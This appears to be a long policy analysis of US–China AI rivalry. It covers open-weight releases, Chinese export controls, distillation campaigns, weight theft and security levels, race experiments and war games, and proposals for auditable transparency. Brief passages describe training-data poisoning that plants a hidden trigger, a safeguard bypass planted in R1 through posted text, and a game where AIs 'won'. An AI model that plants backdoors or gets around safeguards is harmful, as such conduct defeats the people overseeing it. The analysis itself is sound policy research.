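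The value of secrecy to American policy depends on how much Chinese developers need to learn from American companies. Better secrecy would make them fall behind if they need to know how a model was built, but if they need only proof that something is possible, they would keep up as long as American companies continued to release products. R1 is evidence that such proof can be enough, though a single case can't show how often it is.

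### Beijing's offer to developing countries

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping likewise called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing."

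A commerce ministry spokesperson has since made the offer more concrete, promising easier exports of technology that the organization's members need for joint training, technology sharing and rule-making (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua). Easing exports this way would be more selective than publishing a model, because China could favor governments that joined.

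Some developing countries already use Chinese AI heavily. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek's usage in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and some countries where it is popular, such as Cuba and Russia, have little access to American services. But the models that suit poor countries best are probably smaller than those at issue in the race. A small Qwen model can run on a laptop or a phone, while K3 needs a rack of expensive chips.

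The proposal is very different from the bargain Stafford and Trager describe. China would share with countries further behind and ask the leading country for nothing directly, though it might gain customers and support for its views on how to govern AI. American officials have mostly seen the proposal as a bid for influence. The White House's AI Action Plan, published three days before Li's speech, called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies and encouraged American companies to release open models. That September, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

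Chan also wants American companies to release more open models, because otherwise the United States leaves an important way of spreading technology to Chinese developers. He suggests that the government offer them money or other incentives to do so. It would be unusual for the country in the lead to give away models to keep foreign users from adopting its rival's. The United States could limit what it gives away by releasing weights that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones and keeping its best models closed.

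### Keeping people and companies at home

The Chinese government has been much stricter about people and ownership than about published models. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterward that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Researchers know much that technical reports leave out, such as how their company prepares its data and which current experiments look promising.

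Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the deal. New rules on Chinese investment abroad took effect on July 1. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again.

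Meta could have studied any published Chinese model for free. Buying Manus would have given it the team, the unpublished code and the right to whatever the team built next. Beijing's decision suggests that it values these more than a finished model, which loses much of its value within months.

### The export controls proposed in October

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. Some would be banned from export, and others would need a license. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access to them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

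According to 荣, a large model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below it, but Rong counts it among the top ten. The public exemption covers V4 Pro and the open versions of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu never released its weights.

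The treatment of a restricted technology depends on how a company shares it, as the ministry's explanations in 谢 and 黄 and the details in 荣 make clear:

| What the company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Let foreigners use a model online | No license needed |
| Share technology that is already public | No license needed |
| Publish restricted technology as open source | Near-automatic license |
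| Run a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Near-automatic license |
| Install an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary license |
| Export technology for generating malicious code, or a model trained on data that China classes as core | Banned |

The third row matters most for open-weight models. The exemption covers only what a company has already published, so a first release of restricted technology would still need a license. The ministry says it would grant these licenses almost as soon as companies applied. But the government would learn of each release in advance, and it could later make approval harder without changing the list.

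Companies have had to register such exports since the day of the announcement, while the government prepares the final rules. Registration has not stopped releases so far. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available to download at about the time of the announcement (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). On October 22, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for both open releases and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account also said that AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

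The government has considered going further. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Trivium China described Beijing as trying to balance its models' competitiveness against security risks, among other priorities. The ministry says it consulted the companies on the October draft. The draft is much milder than the restrictions Reuters described, so the companies' arguments may have had some effect.

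### Does openness shrink as the gap closes?

If Chinese companies publish mainly because they are behind, they should publish less as they catch up. The draft controls partly follow this logic. A model in the world's top ten would face restrictions that a weaker one would not, so more Chinese models would need licenses as they improved. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry also promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) connect the new list to China's shift from relying on imported technology to also exporting it.

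China dominates solar manufacturing, and the same draft would add 12 solar technologies to the list. The additions include a ban on exporting the methods for making one promising new type of solar panel. The ministry justifies the AI controls mainly by the danger of cyberattacks. That danger can't explain the solar controls, which more plausibly protect China's lead. Beijing might therefore treat AI more like solar power if Chinese developers moved ahead.

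The companies' behavior so far is mixed. Moonshot's licenses have become somewhat stricter. The license for its K2 model of July 2025 required only the largest commercial users to display the model's name, while K3's license puts further conditions on some uses. But Moonshot still published K3's weights and methods, though K3 was the strongest Chinese model when it appeared. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in 2026 under the same permissive license as R1. Alibaba kept its top Qwen models closed in 2025 but later released an open version of Qwen3.8-Max.

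These cases can't settle the question, partly because the gap has not closed steadily. Z.ai and MiniMax also now have shareholders, and 荣 reports that Moonshot plans to list its shares in early 2027. Investors may want these companies to charge for their best models, however far behind American developers they are.

Comparing each company's best internal model with its best open one would give better evidence, as would measuring how long the company waits to release weights after announcing a model. The wait for K3 was 11 days, whereas DeepSeek released R1's weights on the day it announced the model. If the companies closest to the American frontier started to wait longer while weaker ones did not, the gap with American models would be a likely cause. If newly listed companies closed their models first, investors would be the more likely cause. If the delays appeared only in models with strong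 hacking abilities, security would be the better explanation.

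## How much crosses anyway: records of distillation and theft

American companies can keep their training methods secret, but anyone who can use their models can learn from them. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

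The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, based on the size and sophistication of the campaigns. That is evidence of the companies' effort, but it doesn't establish how much they gained from distillation.

They also think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, a weaker claim than that it ordered them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes Beijing as tacitly encouraging the practice but not directing it. Reuters later found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation in general, but none that tell companies to distill American models.

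Some details in the advisory look careless. It lists 12 American models as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. The list for Moonshot has 18 entries, two of which are names for the same Google image model. Another is an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a license allowing this kind of use. These slips do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to look for other evidence.

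### What the companies counted

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

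Nathan Lambert, who has helped train open models in the United States, gives a way to convert these counts into training data. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Applying his assumption to all four companies gives:

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic reported | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
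| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

For comparison, Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its Olmo 3 models. He thinks the amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's was too small to matter. He may be underestimating DeepSeek's amount, since Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill R1 into another model.

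Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It also caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The companies typically reached Claude through resellers that concealed who was using it.

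SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* points out that nobody has independently verified these counts. Anthropic also has an interest in tighter restrictions on its Chinese competitors. But other companies report similar activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

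Chinese researchers have also described the practice themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

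An earlier Reuters review, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models too. These papers are good evidence that distillation is common in China, but weaker evidence about the leading Chinese models, because most of the published projects were small and the researchers had no reason to hide them.

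### What a copy contains

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers published in 2015, the weaker model (the student) sees all the probabilities of the stronger one (the teacher). Training then reduces

L = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ,

where pₖ is the teacher's probability for token *k* and qₖ is the student's. A customer normally sees only the token that the teacher picked, so training can only make that token more likely. But the teacher picks token *k* a fraction pₖ of the time, so over many answers the average result is the same. A copier can therefore make up for limited access by collecting more answers.

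Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful for distillation than answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this by training a small open model on outputs from three commercial American models. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the model solved 3% after training on questions and answers alone, but 52% to 55% after training on worked solutions. The gain on harder mathematics was much smaller, from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text. OpenAI's decision to show only summaries of o1's reasoning would therefore have made copying harder without preventing it.

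The student model also has to be large enough for distillation to work well. On a difficult mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 scored 80%. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 73%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 29%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected.

Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) explains that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training. It cannot copy a whole model. The developer gets examples of what the original model can do, but not its weights, the recipe that produced it or the chips to train a successor. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that the result depends partly on the copier's computing power. The copy is also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

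Reinforcement learning limits the benefit further. The best models now learn largely from their own attempts at problems, as in the method DeepSeek published for R1, and another model's attempts cannot replace these. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American company Zyphra, says that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point for this stage, which produces the larger gains. But another model can still help by setting problems or grading answers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

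### How many months does it save?

No study has measured how many months distillation saves. The closest is an estimate of computing power by Epoch AI, which guesses that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The evidence for this is patchy. For example, Olmo 3 beat comparable open models after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of several techniques its developers used.

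One can convert this estimate into months using Aschenbrenner's figures. He put the yearly gain from better methods at 3.2-fold and expected growing computing power to contribute as much again, for a tenfold gain in total. At that tenfold pace, a threefold saving equals just under six months of progress and a fivefold saving just over eight, close to the six to nine months implied by the estimate from Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic. Both estimates are probably too high, because developers who lost access to American models would find substitutes. The Zyphra researcher thinks Chinese companies distill because it is much cheaper, but could instead hire experts at home to write training examples.

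A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also doubts that distillation is the main factor.

The timing supports the doubters. SCSP estimates that the gap on Epoch AI's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024. Distillation for R1 could therefore explain the end of the decline, but distillation could explain the rest only if there were earlier, undisclosed campaigns.

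*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that Chinese companies' steady lag of a few months since then looks like a cycle in which they copy each new American model. Epoch AI offers another explanation, which is that the gap in computing power has also been fairly steady.

The agencies say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the export order in June, Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before Moonshot introduced K3. Data from Fable 5 could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but it cannot explain the model's architecture or most of its training. Moonshot may have relied more on older Claude models. The White House has also said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The latest in U.S.-China AI competition*. If so,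 smuggled chips may have helped Moonshot as much as copied data did.

ByteDance provides a rough comparison because it started restricting training on rivals' outputs in 2023. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* attributes the policy to ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, who wanted the company to develop its own abilities even if it fell behind for a while. Smaller Chinese companies' models have since overtaken ByteDance's best, according to Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* adds that its coding products did worse than Z.ai's and Moonshot's. One would expect these results if distillation helps, especially with coding, but the companies differ in many other ways, and outsiders cannot tell how strictly ByteDance enforced the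 ban.

### Ordinary practice or theft?

The Chinese government says that distillation is a normal technique and that the United States is trying to suppress competition. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry calls the accusations groundless, says that American companies distill Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts. The foreign ministry dismissed the US advisory on distillation as "smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

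The ministry is right that the practice is common. American companies distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and Nvidia trained some of its models on R1's answers. But in those cases the model's owner allowed it. DeepSeek's license lets others train on R1's outputs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Anthropic also bans customers in China, so the companies it accuses would have had to get around that ban too.

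Breaking a company's terms is a breach of contract, but it is less clear that it is theft. Toner thinks that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as taking trade secrets. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration as accepting small-scale or authorized distillation while treating industrial-scale copying through fake accounts as theft. Calling distillation theft is awkward for American companies, because authors, artists and news organizations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

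When US officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no commitments.

### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

On the public record, only one theft of AI secrets for China's benefit has led to a conviction under the Economic Espionage Act. In January 2026, a federal jury found the former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's AI chips. Mahmood writes that Ding worked with Chinese intelligence officers, but the jury could convict him of economic espionage without finding that he did, if it found he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The verdict does not show that the theft improved any Chinese chip or model.

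The known intrusions at American AI companies are harder to connect to China. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company develops its technology. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. In 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner cites the breach as a theft of valuable AI data but does not attribute it to China. In 2024, OpenAI attributed a series of deceptive emails to a suspected Chinese group but said its defenses had blocked them.

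There is no public proof that China has stolen the weights of a leading American model, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't, since a successful spy would want to keep the theft secret. Mahmood cites a report in which insiders said they believed foreign states regularly steal such weights, but this is suspicion. Weights have leaked in other ways. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to selected researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it online.

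RAND researchers defined five levels of protection for weights in 2024, according to the attackers a company could probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' highest-priority operations.

The RAND team thought the fifth level was not yet achievable and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project placed a typical leading company at about the second level, working toward the third. Anthropic designed the protections it introduced the following month to stop criminals and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that American companies were still vulnerable to intrusions and insiders. These judgments suggest that a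 determined Chinese operation would have a good chance of success, though none is a recent audit of a company's defenses.

### Has anyone sabotaged an AI project?

Mahmood's evidence of Chinese sabotage is about what China could do, and he documents no case in which Chinese agents tampered with an American model. He worries most about poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that a model later misbehaves. In one experiment he cites, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in a model with 13 billion parameters, and larger models did not require more. But the fault only made the model produce gibberish when given a particular phrase. Making a model secretly loyal to China would be much harder, so the experiment does not support his conclusion that such attacks would succeed.

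The confirmed cases Mahmood and others describe involved Chinese models. Mahmood reports that a Western researcher planted a way around R1's safeguards by posting text on the internet. In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training, and later sued him. No foreign government appears to have been involved. DeepSeek restricted registrations in January 2025 because of what it called large-scale attacks on its service. Chinese state media traced some of the traffic to American internet addresses, but attackers often use computers in other countries.

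In their September advisory, US agencies suggest that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This defense is close to sabotage, since it would deliberately corrupt a rival's training data. A Chinese developer could avoid it by not copying, but a legitimate customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers without knowing it.

### Why companies keep selling

Distillation is cheap compared with research. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for text from its mid-range Claude models. At that price, the 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in Lambert's estimate would cost about $2 million to $6 million. The seller therefore receives little for helping a competitor avoid some of the most expensive work.

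Stopping the leak would cost the seller much more, because legitimate customers use models in similar ways. Stricter identity checks discourage some of them, and automatic detection blocks others by mistake. A company could stop letting developers connect their own programs to its best models, but Lambert expects no leading company to give up that business. A company that withheld a model from sale altogether would lose all the revenue from it.

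No company can stop distillation alone, either. The advisory lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among Moonshot's sources, so a Chinese developer that loses access to one can turn to another. A company that restricts its product bears the full loss of revenue, but the benefit to the American lead depends on its competitors doing the same. The companies therefore have a reason to share information about suspected distillers, as Anthropic says it does, and to ask the government for rules that apply to all of them.

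A company can protect a new ability for a while by using the model internally or selling it only to trusted customers. That gives it time to build the next model before anyone can copy this one. But the longer it waits to release the model widely, the more sales it loses and the less outsiders know about how far ahead it is.

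## Experiments and war games about AI races

Researchers use games to study how secrecy affects an AI race because they can replay a game and change what the players know, whereas they can't rerun 2026 with American progress hidden to see whether Chinese developers would have behaved differently. Some have paid volunteers to make simple choices, and others have asked officials and AI specialists to act out a crisis.

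### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points in that round. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

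The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

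These rules imply the following average earnings in a nine-round race:

| A player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe, like the rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe, like the rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once against a safe rival | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data: people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played. The last row of the table may help explain why the two groups played alike. One unsafe choice was enough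 to beat a careful rival, and the higher maximum risk hardly made that choice less attractive.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and its members played unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may not explain this rate, because the groups also differed in nationality: 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe play is not statistically significant in an analysis that accounts for nationality, other personal characteristics and the pairing of players.

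### Does seeing the score make a laggard reckless?

Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analyses that produced the finding in their paper's title. They searched 2,888 decisions by 338 players for patterns, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice right after their opponent had. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would turn a 50% chance into 70%. Imitation may not explain all of this, because the link was weaker, and just missed statistical significance, in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start.

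The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were more likely to play unsafe again.

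The rules also gave a trailing player an unusual reason to be reckless. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose the unsafe option in every remaining round and collect the higher payments without risk. By contrast, a Chinese or American developer that neglected safety could have an accident whether it was ahead or behind.

If the pattern is real, a laggard that learns it is behind may take more risks. Because players also imitated their opponents, the laggard's choices would depend on whether it saw a careful leader or a reckless one. American officials who wanted to reassure China would then do better to publish evidence of precautions than more test scores.

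But the experiment did not test secrecy, because every player saw both sides' positions, last choices, earnings and accumulated risk. Players who couldn't see this information might have relaxed, or assumed the worst and played unsafe from the first round.

Hiding the rival's choices would also rule out some cautious strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed a simplified version of the game with four strategies, two of which copy the opponent's previous move. When the maximum risk was 90%, the only equilibrium was to start safe and then copy, which is impossible for a player who cannot see the opponent's moves. Fudenberg and Koh make a similar point, that restraint can depend on being able to see a rival speed up.

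### Intelligence Rising

War games give players many more options, and the players often know the subject well. Intelligence Rising, a game about the development of advanced AI, typically has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that it takes four to five hours to play. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts at a much shorter version had not worked.

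The facilitators have reviewed 43 games, almost 200 hours of play over four years. They describe cybersecurity as critical to how AI develops in the game, and say that international agreements also recur, though players have trouble making them last. Axios adds that governments that fall behind in the games sometimes turn to military action. This fits the warning in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state facing permanent defeat may attack, and the players did so without a theorist choosing their payoffs.

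The facilitator still has a lot of influence, as one player's account of running China shows. The player gave up some cyber capability to win American support, then pursued it anyway in the hope of a decisive advantage. The player had thought only of anonymous cyberattacks until military force came up in a private conversation with the facilitator. Later the facilitator announced that Chinese and American ships had sunk each other near Taiwan, and China backed down.

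TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris where 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played out an imagined 2026. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That link was the moderator's judgment, not a decision by the Chinese team.

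For the same reason, the number of successful thefts in such games is poor evidence of how often China could steal model weights. Players spend a limited budget of points on cyber capability, so the number of thefts depends partly on how many points the designers require for it. The games are more useful for finding sequences of events that planners had not considered, such as a state trading away its ability to spy and then secretly rebuilding it.

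### When officials hear that a rival is sprinting

RAND researchers run shorter exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players advise an imaginary American president during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. After discussing this news, the players learn that a leading American company believes it has reached AGI and wants government support.

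The players first had to judge whether either claim was credible. Many formal models omit this step by assuming that a disclosure is credible without further evidence. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage.

Players disagreed about how to respond to the same intelligence report, and their advice depended on what they already believed. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Players who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

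Some players also suggested giving American laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. News of Chinese progress would then lead to more information sharing within the United States, and a spy in one of those laboratories would have more to steal.

*Infinite Potential*, a companion report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four runs of a second RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which players responded to a cyberattack. Their recommendations depended on whether they believed China was behind it. A state that secretly sabotaged a rival's training run might therefore avoid retaliation, but it could equally be blamed for an attack by someone else.

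All players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise take American roles, so it cannot show how Beijing would respond to their recommendations. The wider program, which aims to prepare officials rather than predict events, also has few runs per scenario. Girven, writing for RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in 2025, or about six per scenario, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run. An outcome that happens 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of occurring in all six runs, so even if all six had the same outcome, its true frequency would be uncertain.

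Two sessions of another exercise, from the AI Futures Project, gave the cautious role to different countries. In the first, a competent American government that was very worried about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was competent and worried but also considered American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily. A participant in both sessions thought China had much less leverage than the United States. Two games can't establish that, but it is a plausible reason to expect restraint by the leading country to matter more than restraint by the one behind.

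### A randomized war game

War games usually differ from one another in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an outcome. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an early 2023 experiment meant to address this problem. Players with at least ten years of national security experience worked through a crisis between nuclear powers, while researchers randomly varied what the players knew about how far the rival had built AI into its national security institutions. These differences had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

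This is the closest precedent for a test of progress disclosure, and the result is a reason not to assume that news about a rival's AI necessarily changes decisions. But the players were managing a military crisis, not racing to build AI, and they played before most officials had much experience with language models. A lead in adopting existing tools is also less frightening than a lead that might become permanent. Finally, a null result in a war game can mean that there were too few players to detect an effect.

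The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If another team played China and could retaliate, the exercise would help test the theory that threats of sabotage deter both sides.

### The experiment still missing

A better test of secrecy would let players decide what their rivals learn. Researchers could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's game by giving a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start, so that starting positions did not reflect earlier choices. Setbacks would hurt both players, whoever caused them. In some pairs both players would see the score, in others neither would, and in the rest the leader would choose whether to reveal it.

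The first two groups are necessary because leaders who choose to reveal their position may already be more careful people. Comparing them only with leaders who hid it would confuse the effect of the information with the leader's character. In the third group, laggards would also have to guess why a leader had stayed silent.

This project would be fairly small. Based on the spread of choices in the existing experiment, about 135 laggards per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points in unsafe play. Three groups would require 810 players. Paying each player £7, the maximum in the existing experiment, would cost less than £6,000, plus the recruitment site's fees.

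Further versions could let the leader share know-how that moves the laggard forward, or let the laggard steal it. The researchers could vary when the leader learns of a theft. A leader that learns immediately can still change its plans, while one that learns several rounds later may have relied on a lead it no longer had. An experiment could measure whether late discovery makes people retaliate more, though the prospect of losing £2 is a poor substitute for a government's fear of permanent defeat.

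Experienced officials would be better subjects for that question, but each session of a war game produces only one outcome. If late discovery raised the share of games that ended in an attack from 30% to 60%, researchers would need about 40 games with early discovery and 40 with late discovery to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports that it has run hundreds of simulations, so an organization of that size could realistically run 80 games if it used one scenario throughout and had a team play China.

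## Proposals for agreed openness and what their authors estimate

The United States and China have never opened their AI research to each other, so the evidence about what would happen if they did comes from experts' scenarios and guesses. The most detailed scenario is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

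In the scenario, the two governments make a deal around 2029. They trace almost all AI chips and move them into data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. Each country regulates its own companies, but both keep to a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. They raise the ceiling together until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights".

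Leading American companies would have to publish the methods they now hide, and Chinese companies would have to stop giving away the weights of their most advanced models.

### Four levels of openness

The AI Futures Project compares four regimes that differ in who learns the algorithmic secrets. Under all four, each government can see how the other country's chips are being used, the public can keep using advanced models, and developers protect model weights against theft by foreign states.

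The project prefers total research transparency, under which almost everything a company's researchers can see would be public, including code, experiments and training runs. Anyone could pay to run experiments on the latest models. The weights, much of the training data and some training settings would stay in a database that no human could read directly. To stop anyone from smuggling the weights out, each research site could send out only about one megabyte per second, and a copy of everything it sent would go into a public archive.

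At that rate, a thief would need 32 days to steal the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 2.8 terabytes, using the whole connection, or almost nine years secretly using 1% of it. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says such a theft would take decades, so he may be assuming larger models or stricter limits.

Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site alongside American and Chinese auditors. The public sees only reports that both sides have approved, with sensitive parts removed. But the researchers can go home, so the project expects most leaks to come from what they remember.

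Algorithmic security closes that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their outside communication. Even written reports are too risky, because someone could hide information in them. The weights still go to the data centers that serve customers. Everyone outside is unable to check the evidence and has to rely on the auditors' judgment.

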